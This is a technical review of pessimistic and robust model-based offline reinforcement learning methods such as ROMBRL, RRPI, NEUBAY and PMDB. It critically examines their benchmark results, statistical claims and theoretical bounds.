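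A single dataset accounts for more than a third of ROMBRL's lead over MOBILE. On Hopper medium-expert, ROMBRL scored 111.9 and MOBILE 79.6, with a standard deviation of 45.5 across MOBILE's three runs. That spread suggests that two runs did well and one almost completely failed. Over the other eleven datasets, ROMBRL's lead is 4.8 points instead of 7.0.

RAMBO's low average comes largely from Walker2d, where it scored 13.7 on the medium data and 19.5 on the medium-expert data. Rigter and colleagues measured 86.9 and 68.3 on the same datasets without noise. On HalfCheetah medium, RAMBO scored 78.1 and slightly beat ROMBRL.

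Chen, Xu and colleagues compared ROMBRL's three update rules only on Walker2d medium, where simple alternation, the rule that RAMBO uses, came last. RAMBO's result on HalfCheetah medium suggests that simple alternation can do just as well on other tasks, so the large gain from the full rule may not carry over to them.

The noise was fairly mild because random errors with a mean of zero partly cancel over time. If a quantity rose by the same amount at each of 100 steps, the accumulated error would have a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent of the total rise, ignoring the robot's reactions. By contrast, a more slippery floor that reduced every movement by 5 per cent would reduce the total by 5 per cent.

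Chen, Xu and colleagues also doubled the noise from 5 to 10 per cent on the four Hopper datasets, and ROMBRL's scores did not fall. On each dataset, they compared it only with the method that had scored best among the others at 5 per cent. ROMBRL scored higher on all four, by 0.3 to 9 points. The extra noise lowered the other methods' scores by at most about 5 points, so Hopper may be too easy a test.

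### The price of robustness without noise

For nine of the datasets, leaving out the random ones, Chen, Xu and colleagues compare scores with and without noise.

| Method | Average without noise | Average with 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| EDAC | 93.0 | 68.3 |
| RORL | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| COMBO | 89.3 | 72.2 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 |

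ROMBRL scores 3.1 points lower than MOBILE without noise and 8.1 points higher with it. If only the average score matters, ROMBRL is the better choice when the chance of such noise at deployment is above about 28 per cent. Chen, Xu and colleagues regard the slightly lower score without noise as the expected result of training for the worst case instead of for one known environment.

RAMBO also trains against a pessimistic model, but it scores well below MOBILE in both conditions. Training against an adversary therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, and the loss in score depends heavily on the algorithm. CQL loses only about 4 per cent of its score to the noise, although it was not designed for this kind of robustness.

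The table could exaggerate some of the losses, because the noise-free scores of the other methods come from a public code repository, whereas Chen, Xu and colleagues ran the noisy tests themselves. If one of their training runs failed for an unrelated reason, the failure would look like an effect of noise. MOBILE's apparent failure on Hopper medium-expert may be such a case. If that run had matched the other two, MOBILE's average with noise would be about 89, still some 4 points below ROMBRL's. Running each trained policy both with and without noise would remove this doubt.

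In *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), robust policies often scored higher than ordinary ones even in the original environment, with no disturbances. The paper attributes this to better exploration, which would not help an agent that learns from a fixed dataset.

### Effect sizes from three seeds

The captions for the ROMBRL results list three random seeds, but the appendix lists five for all reported results. Chen, Xu and colleagues measure the improvements with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread across seeds. Cohen's d is 4.1 for ROMBRL against MOBILE on the noisy tasks.

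They treat a Cohen's d of 2 or more as statistically significant, but d is not a significance test. With three runs per method, a d of 2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07 in an ordinary t-test, above the usual 0.05 threshold. With five runs, the p-value would be about 0.01. The difference from MOBILE is significant at the 0.05 level with either number of runs.

A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it. A large d can also reflect consistent runs more than a large improvement. ROMBRL leads RORL by 15.4 points with a d of 40.4, but leads another robust method, RFQI, by 46.8 points with a d of only 30.7. The seeds vary only the training, so a high d is no evidence that the result would hold for other robots or disturbances.

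### Control of a simulated fusion plasma

The D4RL robots move deterministically, so Chen, Xu and colleagues also tested ROMBRL on a simulated tokamak with random dynamics. The agent had to track a target for electron density, ion rotation, or the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure. The targets came from nine experiments on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego that were excluded from the training data. The score is the negative of the total squared error over an episode, so closer to zero is better.

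ROMBRL had the best average score at −47.1, ahead of CQL at −68.3 and COMBO at −73.6. MOBILE and RAMBO scored −155.5 and −167.6. ROMBRL was best at following density and rotation, and second to EDAC on the pressure ratio.

The rotation task accounts for about three quarters of ROMBRL's lead over MOBILE. ROMBRL scored −10.6 on it, MOBILE −257.6, and RAMBO −300.3 with a standard deviation of 260.5 across seeds. Without rotation, ROMBRL would average about −65 and COMBO, the next best, about −76. Chen, Xu and colleagues conclude that ROMBRL's improvement over every other method is statistically significant, but d is only 1.9 against RAMBO, below their own threshold, because RAMBO's runs vary so much.

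They did not tune any method for these tasks and gave each one its settings from Walker2d medium-expert. This treats the methods equally, but some of the poor scores may come from unsuitable settings. They also tested only with added noise, so the results do not show how much robustness reduces performance in the undisturbed simulator.

The simulator is another learned model, an ensemble of neural networks trained on data from DIII-D. A policy that exploited an error in that ensemble would still score well in the test. The experiment shows that ROMBRL can handle a stochastic environment, but not that it could control a real tokamak.

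### RRPI and disagreement between models

Lin and colleagues tested RRPI without added noise on eighteen D4RL datasets, including expert and full-replay data, with four seeds. RRPI averaged 89.1, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, 68.0 for RAMBO and 65.1 for MOReL. PMDB optimizes performance at a chosen percentile of the plausible models instead of in the worst one.

The difference between RRPI's and PMDB's averages comes from one dataset, Walker2d medium-replay, where RRPI scored 96.4 and PMDB 79.9. Without it, the averages would be almost identical, so the table gives little reason to prefer the worst case to a percentile.

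RAMBO beat RRPI on three datasets, all of them for HalfCheetah:

| HalfCheetah dataset | RAMBO | RRPI |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Medium | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| Full-replay | 87.0 | 83.7 |

When Lin and colleagues replaced the worst member of the ensemble with a random one, the score fell by about 10 per cent on a typical dataset. The losses ranged from 1.2 per cent on HalfCheetah expert to 71.9 per cent on Hopper random. The runs also became less consistent on every dataset, and on Hopper medium-expert their standard deviation rose 34-fold. This test is better evidence for pessimism than the comparison with other algorithms, because only the choice of model changed.

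Lin and colleagues also recorded how much the networks disagreed about the next state along the policy's path. The estimated values dropped sharply where disagreement rose, and the policy learned to avoid those places during training. RRPI takes the lowest value among the networks, so some drop is built into the method. The result shows that the method lowers its estimates where the networks disagree, but not that they disagree where their predictions are wrong.

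### The limits of D4RL

Scores on several D4RL datasets no longer distinguish good methods from one another. On Hopper medium-expert, five of the methods in Lin and colleagues' table score between 108.8 and 112.7, and two of them use no transition model. According to Rigter and colleagues, imitating the best tenth of the trajectories in medium-expert data can work better than offline reinforcement learning.

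Scores for the same algorithm also vary between papers. On Walker2d medium-expert, RAMBO scores 68.3 in Rigter and colleagues' own table and 56.7 in Lin and colleagues'. On Walker2d random, it scores 11.5 and 0.0, respectively. A difference of a few points on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that one method is better, especially when the scores come from different papers.

Rigter and colleagues say the most common practice for model-based offline methods is to do limited tuning in the test simulator, so published scores may be higher than a designer with only a recorded dataset would get. Chen, Xu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using the same radius on every task.

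D4RL is also a poor test of the theory behind KL sets, because the guarantee does not cover Gaussian models of its deterministic robots. A good score can show that an algorithm works in practice, but not that it works for the reason given in the theorem or that pessimism is necessary. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proposes an agent, NEUBAY, that does not use pessimism.

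### Heavier robots and slippery floors

Herremans and colleagues tested their KL-based method, RMBPO, against lasting changes to the robot or its surroundings. They trained it in one simulated environment and then changed the mass of a pendulum, or the torso mass and floor friction of the hopper and the walker. In a separate test, they changed the amount of random noise in the robot's actions. They compared RMBPO with the algorithm it builds on, Janner and colleagues' MBPO, so the main difference was the pessimistic second network.

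RMBPO did better in most of the tests, both on average and at the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. Herremans and colleagues present these results only as graphs. They used three seeds and reported ordinary averages because the interquartile mean, a common alternative, leaves out the worst runs. That choice is sensible because the worst runs matter most in a study of robustness. RMBPO often did worse than RARL, an older method that can disturb the simulator during training.

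The weight on the pessimism ranged from 0.001 for the walker and 0.004 for the hopper to 0.3 for the pendulum. Herremans and colleagues suspect that the best weight depends on the size of the state space, but they have no rule for choosing the weight.

The 2026 version, *Robust Reinforcement Learning in a Sample-Efficient Setting*, changes two properties of the environment at once. RMBPO had fewer episodes with very low returns than MBPO, and was competitive with other robust methods while using less data. In the original environment, its returns were sometimes lower than MBPO's.

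This version also adds a lower bound on the policy's real return, which the earlier paper lacked. The bound starts from the return in the pessimistic model and subtracts several error terms, one of which is

2γ r_max ε / (1−γ)²

where r_max is the largest reward and ε is the largest average total variation distance, at any step, between the pessimistic and fitted models. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, this term is 198, although no return can exceed 100. The bound treats the added pessimism as one more source of error, so it cannot explain why RMBPO is more robust.

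Because RMBPO works online, these experiments are no evidence that KL-based pessimism protects against gaps in a fixed dataset.

### Walking robots trained offline

The evidence from physical robots comes from a method without a KL set. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies for the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. Their model, RWM-U, includes an ensemble of five predictors. As in MOPO, the agent subtracts a penalty from the reward where the predictors disagree. It plans 100 simulated steps ahead, far more than the two or five that RAMBO uses.

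On ANYmal D, they varied the mixture of simulated and real data while keeping the total at a million transitions.

| Training data or policy | Normalised score on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 simulated transitions | 0.82 |
| 800,000 simulated, 200,000 real | 0.91 |
| 600,000 simulated, 400,000 real | 0.78 |
| 400,000 simulated, 600,000 real | 0.59 |
| The policy that collected the data | 0.79 |
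| A policy trained online in a tuned simulator | 0.88 |

The best mixture beat both the policy that collected the data and the policy that could practise freely in a simulator. With more real data, performance fell and the robot failed more often. Li, Krause and Hutter explain that the real recordings contain few risky movements or failures, so the model learns little about them. The penalty did not make up for the missing information. It is unclear where the larger real datasets came from, since the appendix describes collecting only about 200,000 real transitions in total.

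They also varied the weight of the penalty. With a weight of 0.2, the policies exploited the model, earning high rewards in it while the robots had unstable gaits and frequent collisions. With a weight of 2, the policies were too cautious, and the robots stood still or made small, ineffective movements. A weight of 1 produced stable walking. Li, Krause and Hutter identified this weight by checking the policies against the real dynamics, so the experiment doesn't show how to find a good weight from the dataset alone.

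A further test supports using disagreement between the predictors as a warning of prediction error. When the model predicted a long sequence of ANYmal D's movements, the disagreement rose along with the actual error. The test used recorded movements, so it could not reveal mistakes that all the predictors share outside those recordings. Lin and colleagues did not check whether disagreement rises with error in RRPI.

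Chen, Xu and colleagues report no test of ROMBRL on a physical system, and Herremans and colleagues report none of RMBPO. The walking robots are good evidence that penalising uncertainty can make offline training work on hardware, but only indirect evidence for KL sets, which also take into account how much a model error would lower the policy's value.

### Predicted and realised returns

Most of these experiments report only the reward a policy earned in the test environment, which isn't enough to tell whether the policy exploited the model. For example, if two policies both score 70, but the model predicted 110 for the first and 70 for the second, the first has probably exploited the model, while the second may just be cautious.

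Adding noise does not solve this problem, because it changes the environment. A policy trained in a perfect model, with no errors to exploit, could still fail once noise was added. ROMBRL's performance drops only slightly under noise, which shows that its policy tolerates the change, but not how accurately ROMBRL predicted the policy's return.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation as a reversed ranking of policies between the model and the real environment. Detecting it requires estimating the values of at least two policies in both. The penalty test on the walking robots comes close to this. The lightly penalised policy looked very good in the model but walked worse than the moderately penalised one.

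*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) compares predicted and actual returns more directly. For four simulated tasks, it subtracts the return of one real trajectory from the agent's estimate. Agents trained offline showed a pronounced mismatch throughout training, which the paper attributes to the lack of new experience to correct the model. But on one task, in which a four-legged robot runs using camera images, overestimating returns seemed to harm the agent less, so the error in the predicted value does not fully measure the harm. The paper suggests comparing the average predicted reward with the reward collected in the test.

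*Dream-MPC* reports a small gap between predicted and actual returns, but this evidence is narrower because it comes from a single task, with three seeds and ten test episodes per seed.

A mathematical bound can limit the gap without a test in the real environment, if its assumptions hold. In *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), which uses a Wasserstein set instead of a KL set, the model may overstate the expected value of the next state by at most ε₁. The agent's final estimate is then too high by at most

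γε₁ / (1−γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε₁ = 0.1, this is 9.9 on a scale that runs to 100. The agent would still need a reliable value for ε₁.

For KL sets, a direct test would compare each trained policy's return in the fitted model, its return in the pessimistic model and its real return. If the fitted-model return were well above the real return, the policy would be earning rewards in the fitted model that do not exist in reality. If the pessimistic-model return were also above the real return, the pessimistic value would have failed as a lower bound. ROMBRL already trains both models, so on D4RL this test would need only extra simulated rollouts.

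## Evidence that pessimism can cost performance

Without noise, ROMBRL scored about three points below MOBILE, a small loss given its robustness. Pessimism can reduce performance far more when the data lack the best actions, because a pessimistic agent has no reason to try them. Ni, Derman and colleagues argue this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their agent, NEUBAY, maximises its average return over the plausible models instead of its lowest. It also keeps the full history of the current episode, which lets it work out during deployment which of the models fits the real environment.

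### An action missing from the data

Their main example is a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two actions (arms) that each give a random reward of 1 or 0. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the dataset contains 1,000 pulls of it. The second arm gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability p and was never pulled in the dataset. An episode lasts 100 pulls.

A shared KL(P̂‖P) budget does not constrain the model of an arm that never appears in the data, so the ambiguity set includes a model with p = 0. In that model, each pull of the second arm wastes about half a point of reward, so the policy with the highest worst-case value never pulls it, even if the true p is 0.99. Ni and colleagues reproduced this with a reward penalty based on disagreement between fitted models, which was about ten times larger for the second arm than for the first. With a large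 enough penalty, the agent always chose the first arm.

The Bayesian agent tried the second arm for a while and then settled on the better one. It did slightly worse than the penalised agent when p was below 0.5 and clearly better when p was above 0.5. For a rough idea of the size of these differences, suppose an agent pulls the second arm ten times, stays with it if at least six pulls give a reward, and otherwise switches to the first arm for the remaining 90.

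| True p of the second arm | Average return if the agent never tries it | Average return with ten trial pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 47 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 53 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99 |

The trial loses at most 5 points and can gain up to 50. If every value of p is equally likely, the rule averages about 60.

This advantage comes entirely from learning during the episode. With only one pull, the second arm would give an average reward of 0.5, the same as the first, so the agent would gain nothing by trying it. The example is consistent with CPPO's guarantee, which compares the agent only with policies that the data cover. The pessimistic agent matches the best covered policy, which is to pull the first arm every time.

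### The theorem on Bayesian and pessimistic policies

Ni and colleagues also prove a theorem about the gap between the two approaches. It uses a close variant of Uehara and Sun's coverage coefficient C, the largest ratio, across candidate models, of error on a policy's path to error on the data. The Bayesian version, C_B, averages both errors over the posterior before dividing. Suppose one model has a mean squared error of 0.01 on both the path and the data, and another has an error of 0.5 on the path and zero on the data. The second model makes C infinite. If the posterior gives the two models probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, C_B is only 0.059/0.009, or about 6.6.

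Let π_Bayes be the policy with the highest average value over the posterior, and π_best the best policy in the real environment. For any γ above 1/2, the theorem states that there exist a dataset, an ambiguity set of k models and a posterior for which, with some positive probability α₀,

V*(π_Bayes) − V*(π_pess) > 8r_max/(1−γ)² × √( ln(k/α₀)/N ) × [ √C(π_pess) − √max{ C_B(π_best), C_B(π_Bayes) } ]

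where r_max is the largest reward. The proof subtracts an upper bound on the Bayesian policy's shortfall from a lower bound on the pessimistic policy's shortfall. The lower bound comes from a bandit whose first arm pays with probability 0.5 and whose second pays with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. The dataset has so few pulls of the second arm that it cannot reliably distinguish the two cases.

The theorem is weaker than it looks because its right-hand side is positive only if the pessimistic policy has poor coverage, and a pessimistic policy usually stays where coverage is good. In the bandit used in the proof, the pessimistic policy always pulls the first arm, on which both models agree, so C(π_pess) is zero. The bracket is then negative, so the theorem gives only a negative lower bound on the Bayesian policy's advantage and does not show that the Bayesian policy performs better.

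A direct calculation still shows that the Bayesian policy can outperform the pessimistic one. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the first arm is worth 50 and the second either 60 or 40. The pessimistic agent takes the first arm and forgoes 10 if the second is better. A Bayesian agent that gives the favourable model a probability above one half takes the second arm and gains 10 if that model is true. If the unfavourable model is true, it loses up to 10 before it finds out. Which agent does better therefore depends on the environment, and the theorem does not establish which kind of environment is more common.

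### Errors from the critic instead of the model

Another objection concerns the reason why pessimistic algorithms work in practice. Most of them simulate only a few steps from each recorded state and use a critic to estimate the rest of the return. The critic learns by bootstrapping, which means that it updates its estimate for one state using its own estimate for the next:

Q(s,a) ← r + γQ(s′,a′)

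Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and left everything else unchanged. MOBILE's average score on nine D4RL datasets fell from 96.7 to 38.5, and its score on each of the three Walker2d datasets fell below 8. A perfect model has no uncertainty to penalise, so MOBILE and all other methods that rely on uncertainty penalties reduce to the same unpenalised procedure.

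The model is exact, so this failure cannot be model exploitation. Sims and colleagues trace it to states that a rollout can reach only on its last step, which they call edge-of-reach states. These states appear in the simulated data as next states but never as the starting state of a transition. The critic therefore uses its value estimates for them to update other states, but never corrects those estimates. If it values an edge-of-reach state at 50 when the true value is 10, it also overvalues the states leading there, and the policy learns to head toward it.

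Two further results support this explanation. The critic's estimates implied rewards of about 100 million per step, but the simulated rewards stayed below 10. In a small two-dimensional test environment, Sims and colleagues gave the critic the correct values at edge-of-reach states only. This changed the estimates at 0.4 per cent of the states used in training, and the agent then learned successfully.

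The paper's own method, RAVL, removes the penalty on model uncertainty. It trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state. It averaged 93.8 on the nine datasets with the learned model and 96.0 with the true one. RAVL is still pessimistic, but about the critics' estimates rather than the transition model.

The critique makes D4RL scores harder to interpret. The usual penalties tend to be large where the disagreement between RAVL's critics is large, so they may have helped mainly by correcting the critic. RAMBO and ROMBRL also use short rollouts, and their gains could have the same cause. However, the experiment does not show that KL sets fail when P̂ is exact, because a set with a fixed positive radius would still contain pessimistic models and give the agent some protection. Sims and colleagues also note that learned models are very accurate on D4RL and that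 model errors could matter more elsewhere.

### Why long rollouts can reduce overestimation

NEUBAY deals with the same problem by simulating many more steps. After a rollout of H steps, the estimated return is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H Q(s_H, a_H)

Only the last term comes from the critic, and its weight shrinks as H grows. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the critic's estimate at the end of the rollout is 50 too high. The resulting error in the value estimate at the start is about 48 for a 5-step rollout, 26 for 64 steps and 0.3 for 512 steps.

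The learned model supplies the rewards during a rollout, so a longer rollout replaces critic errors with model errors. The proof by Ni and colleagues compares the estimate with the policy's value in the learned model, not in the real environment. Long rollouts therefore don't protect against a policy that exploits false rewards in the model.

Janner and colleagues found 500-step rollouts too inaccurate to learn from. NEUBAY makes them usable in two ways. It uses layer normalisation, which rescales the network's features to a fixed length, to limit how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without layer normalisation, the predictions for one HalfCheetah dataset diverged after about ten steps. NEUBAY also stops a rollout when its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was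 between 64 and 512 steps.

When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts earlier by lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, the average score on twelve D4RL locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The critic then greatly overestimated the policy's returns.

Pessimistic methods can also use long rollouts. MOReL can simulate up to 500 steps because its HALT state keeps the critic from assigning high values to uncertain regions. Ni and colleagues describe ADM-v2, a 2026 method that simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and performs well with an uncertainty penalty. Very long rollouts could lower its performance when the penalty was only light.

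### NEUBAY's results on 33 datasets

NEUBAY trains 128 networks on the data and keeps the 100 that best predict held-out transitions. Each rollout uses one of these networks throughout, so its errors stay consistent from step to step, whereas the worst case in a rectangular set can use a different model at each step. Ni and colleagues tested the agent on four groups of simulated tasks: D4RL locomotion, NeoRL, Adroit and AntMaze. NeoRL has the same kinds of robots as D4RL locomotion, but its data come from more deterministic policies and cover fewer situations. In Adroit, a robot hand manipulates objects. AntMaze contains the maze tasks on which RAMBO did poorly.

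| Group | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best model-based rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

On D4RL locomotion, NEUBAY scores about the same as MOBILE, which averaged 80.0, and well above RAMBO, which averaged 68.9. On AntMaze, it scores clearly below the best pessimistic method. Ni and colleagues report that NEUBAY has the best average so far on seven datasets, with three of the improvements statistically significant. Some of the others are tiny, such as from 81.0 to 81.1 on one NeoRL dataset. They also list an improvement from 74.1 to 91.3 on a pen-turning dataset, but ReBRAC, a method without a transition model, scored 102.8 there. They tuned two settings for each dataset in the test environment, as is common in this field.

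The results depend strongly on the data. Ni and colleagues sort the datasets by how well the recorded policies performed and how many different situations they covered.

| Kind of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The first row fits the bandit example. If the recorded policies were poor, an agent that stays close to the data will also be poor. When the data is narrow but comes from fairly good policies, staying close to it is sensible, and the models are unreliable everywhere else. On the Hopper medium data, NEUBAY scored 54.2, while the best method scored 110.8.

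The most direct evidence about pessimism comes from adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY. The averages leave out two AntMaze and three Adroit datasets on which NEUBAY scored close to zero.

| Group | No penalty | Weight 0.04 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
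| Adroit | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Heavy penalties clearly reduced performance, including on six of the eight low-quality datasets. But the comparison favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for that version and then kept them fixed. Using a single penalty weight for a whole group of datasets also obscures large differences between them. On Hopper medium, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, almost matching the best method's score.

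The experiments offer less support for the bandit's main lesson, that adapting during use brings large gains. When Ni and colleagues removed the agent's memory, so that it saw only the current state, its average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and from 43.2 to 1.3 on AntMaze, but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. Memory is essential in some tasks, but on the walking and running robots most of NEUBAY's performance comes from other parts of the method, such as the long rollouts.

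### When averaging is the wrong choice

Exploration carries little risk in the bandit because a bad pull loses only half a point, but a real robot or patient may not recover from a bad trial. Suppose pulling the second arm has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the machine. Trying the arm gains about 10 points on average, so an agent that maximises the average will accept the risk if a breakdown loses less than about 1,000 points. The machine's owner may not want to take that risk even once. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest bringing back uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

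A pessimistic agent needs an ambiguity set that contains the true model. A Bayesian agent needs this too, but it also needs roughly correct probabilities for the models because it averages over them. In the bandit, the data contain no information about the second arm, so the 100 networks' predictions for it depend on their random starting weights and on how neural networks extrapolate. If the data contain no breakdowns, the networks may all give a breakdown a probability near zero, and the agent would then try the arm however harmful a breakdown would be. Performance also depends on the number of networks. NEUBAY's average score on D4RL locomotion fell from 80.1 to 65.9 when it used 5 networks instead of 100.

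NEUBAY also has some cautious features. It stops rollouts where the models disagree, although it does not lower the reward there. It also trains ten critics and uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates in each update, a standard technique against overestimation. Ni and colleagues do not count such general techniques as "explicit conservatism", and report that this one plays a secondary role. So the experiments show that an agent can do without a worst-case objective on many tasks, but they do not show that it can ignore uncertainty.

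### Objectives between the average and the worst case

Several methods keep some pessimism without planning for the single worst model. One is PMDB, introduced in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022). It starts from a belief, a probability distribution over transition models. At each state-action pair, it draws N models from the belief, ranks them by the expected value of the next state, and uses the one with the k-th lowest value.

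On average, this is the same as planning with a belief that gives extra weight to bad models. If F is the share of the belief that lies on models with a lower value than a given one, PMDB multiplies that model's probability by a factor proportional to

F^(k−1) × (1−F)^(N−k)

For N > 1, this factor is largest at the quantile (k−1)/(N−1). With N = k = 1, the factor is constant and the agent plans for the average. With k = 1 and a very large N, it plans for the worst model in the belief. Guo and colleagues prove that the value falls as N grows and rises as k grows, so a designer can predict the effect of changing either number.

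The difference between PMDB and worst-case planning is easiest to see when bad models are rare. Suppose a plan is worth 10 in 99 per cent of the models and 0 in the rest, and a safe alternative is always worth 1. If the ambiguity set includes the bad models, a worst-case agent chooses the safe plan. With N = 10 and k = 2, PMDB values the first plan at 0 only if at least two of the ten draws are bad, which happens about 0.4 per cent of the time. It therefore values that plan at about 9.96 overall and chooses it.

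Guo and colleagues also argue that a fixed ambiguity set can make value estimates more pessimistic than its confidence level suggests. A set that holds 95 per cent of the belief may leave out many models in which a given policy does well, so the worst value inside the set can be far below the policy's 5th percentile. A shared KL budget has the same problem, as the earlier example with 100 state-action pairs showed.

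PMDB beat the earlier methods on 9 of 18 D4RL datasets, using the same settings on all of them. The worst-case method RRPI later achieved almost the same average, so PMDB's softer objective has not shown a clear advantage on these tasks. PMDB also gives up the lower bound, since its value for a policy can exceed the true value even if the belief includes the true model. The argument for why pessimism protects an agent therefore no longer applies.

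Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, extend PMDB. Their method, PhyB, also draws N models at each step but mixes the k with the lowest values instead of choosing one. It finds the weights α₁, …, α_k that minimise

Σ αᵢqᵢ + λ Σ αᵢ ln αᵢ

where qᵢ is the value of continuing under model i. The solution gives each model a weight proportional to e^(−qᵢ/λ). If the three lowest values are 2, 4 and 8, the mixture is worth about 3.4 at λ = 4 and 2.3 at λ = 1. A plain average of the three would be 4.7.

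These exponential weights have the same form as those of the worst model in a KL(P‖P̂) ball. Apart from a constant, the second sum is λ times the KL divergence between the weights and equal weights. PhyB therefore applies a KL penalty to the weights on whole models, whereas the earlier methods limit the probabilities of next states.

Lin, Wang and Zheng report state-of-the-art results on D4RL with fixed settings, but their guarantee is weak. If the drawn models include the true one with probability at least 1 − α, the expected overestimate is at most

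2αγ²r_max d/(1−γ)³ + λγ ln k/(1−γ)

where d is a total variation distance that measures how far the true model can be from the nearest mixture when it is missing. A finite set of neural networks will rarely include the true model. Even if it always did, the second term would remain, and at γ = 0.99, λ = 0.1 and k = 5 it is about 16.

A third approach changes what the agent compares. ARMOR, which Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures each policy against a reference policy, such as the one already in use. Ni and colleagues describe its adversary as minimising the difference in value between the two. The agent then solves

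max over π of min over P of { V^π(P) − V^π_ref(P) }

The reference policy scores zero in every model, so the best score is at least zero. If the ambiguity set contains the true model, the chosen policy therefore performs at least as well as the reference in the real environment, however large the set is.

An agent that chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value can do worse than if it had kept its reference policy. Suppose the reference policy has a value of 9 in one model and 3 in another, and an alternative has values of 5 and 4. The alternative has the higher worst case, so a pessimistic agent chooses it and gets 4 less than the reference would have earned if the first model is true. An agent that maximizes its worst-case improvement over the reference would keep the reference, because the alternative's improvement is −4 in the first model and +1 in the second, while the reference's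 is 0 in both.

ARMOR can improve on the reference policy only if another policy does better in every plausible model, and the true model must still be in the set. On two Adroit pen datasets, ARMOR scored 72.8 and 51.4, close to the 71.0 and 51.9 from copying the recorded actions. NEUBAY did much worse on the first dataset (20.8) and much better on the second (91.3).

### When the agent can collect new data

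Many agents train offline and then continue learning in the real environment, and caution in the first stage can slow learning in the second. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies that range from optimistic, with the highest predicted return, to pessimistic, with the lowest model uncertainty. After further training, the most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, but the most optimistic one did best when the robot's dynamics and rewards changed. The same reversal occurred in four controlled settings.

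Their method, HiP3, therefore postpones the choice. It trains a pool of policies offline with different balances between predicted return and uncertainty. Online, it keeps the best few, learns which one to use in each state, and continues training the policy it selects. After 100,000 online steps on twelve D4RL datasets, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on the original tasks and 77.3 on the changed ones. Cal-QL, which starts from pessimistic value estimates, averaged 65.7 and 44.3.

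MBPO, which used no offline data, averaged 59.4 on the changed tasks and also beat Cal-QL. This suggests that pessimistic pretraining can be worse than none when the task changes. However, MBPO and HiP3 both use a transition model and Cal-QL doesn't, which could explain part of the difference. Keeping several policies brought no benefit when the data was good and the task was unchanged. On the three medium-expert datasets, Cal-QL averaged about 105 and HiP3 about 93. HiP3 measures pessimism by model uncertainty, so these results are only indirect evidence about KL sets.

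According to Ni and colleagues, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvári also showed in 2025 that optimism can be better than pessimism in bandits, depending on how many online pulls remain. Similarly, if every p is equally likely, the earlier rule with ten trial pulls gains nothing over the first arm when only 10 pulls remain, about 10 points when 100 remain, and about 112 when 1,000 remain.

A pessimistic agent also tends to collect uninformative data, because it avoids states where its model is uncertain. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, address this in imitation learning, where an agent copies an expert without seeing a reward. They train two policies on one shared model. The main policy subtracts the model's uncertainty from its reward, while a second policy, the explorer, adds it. The explorer receives this bonus only to the extent that, according to the model, the main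 policy could return to expert-like behaviour from the state the explorer reaches. The explorer controls 150 of the 500 steps in each training episode, and the main policy acts alone after training. Chen, Wang and colleagues report better imitation and robustness for the same amount of real interaction on locomotion, navigation and manipulation tasks.
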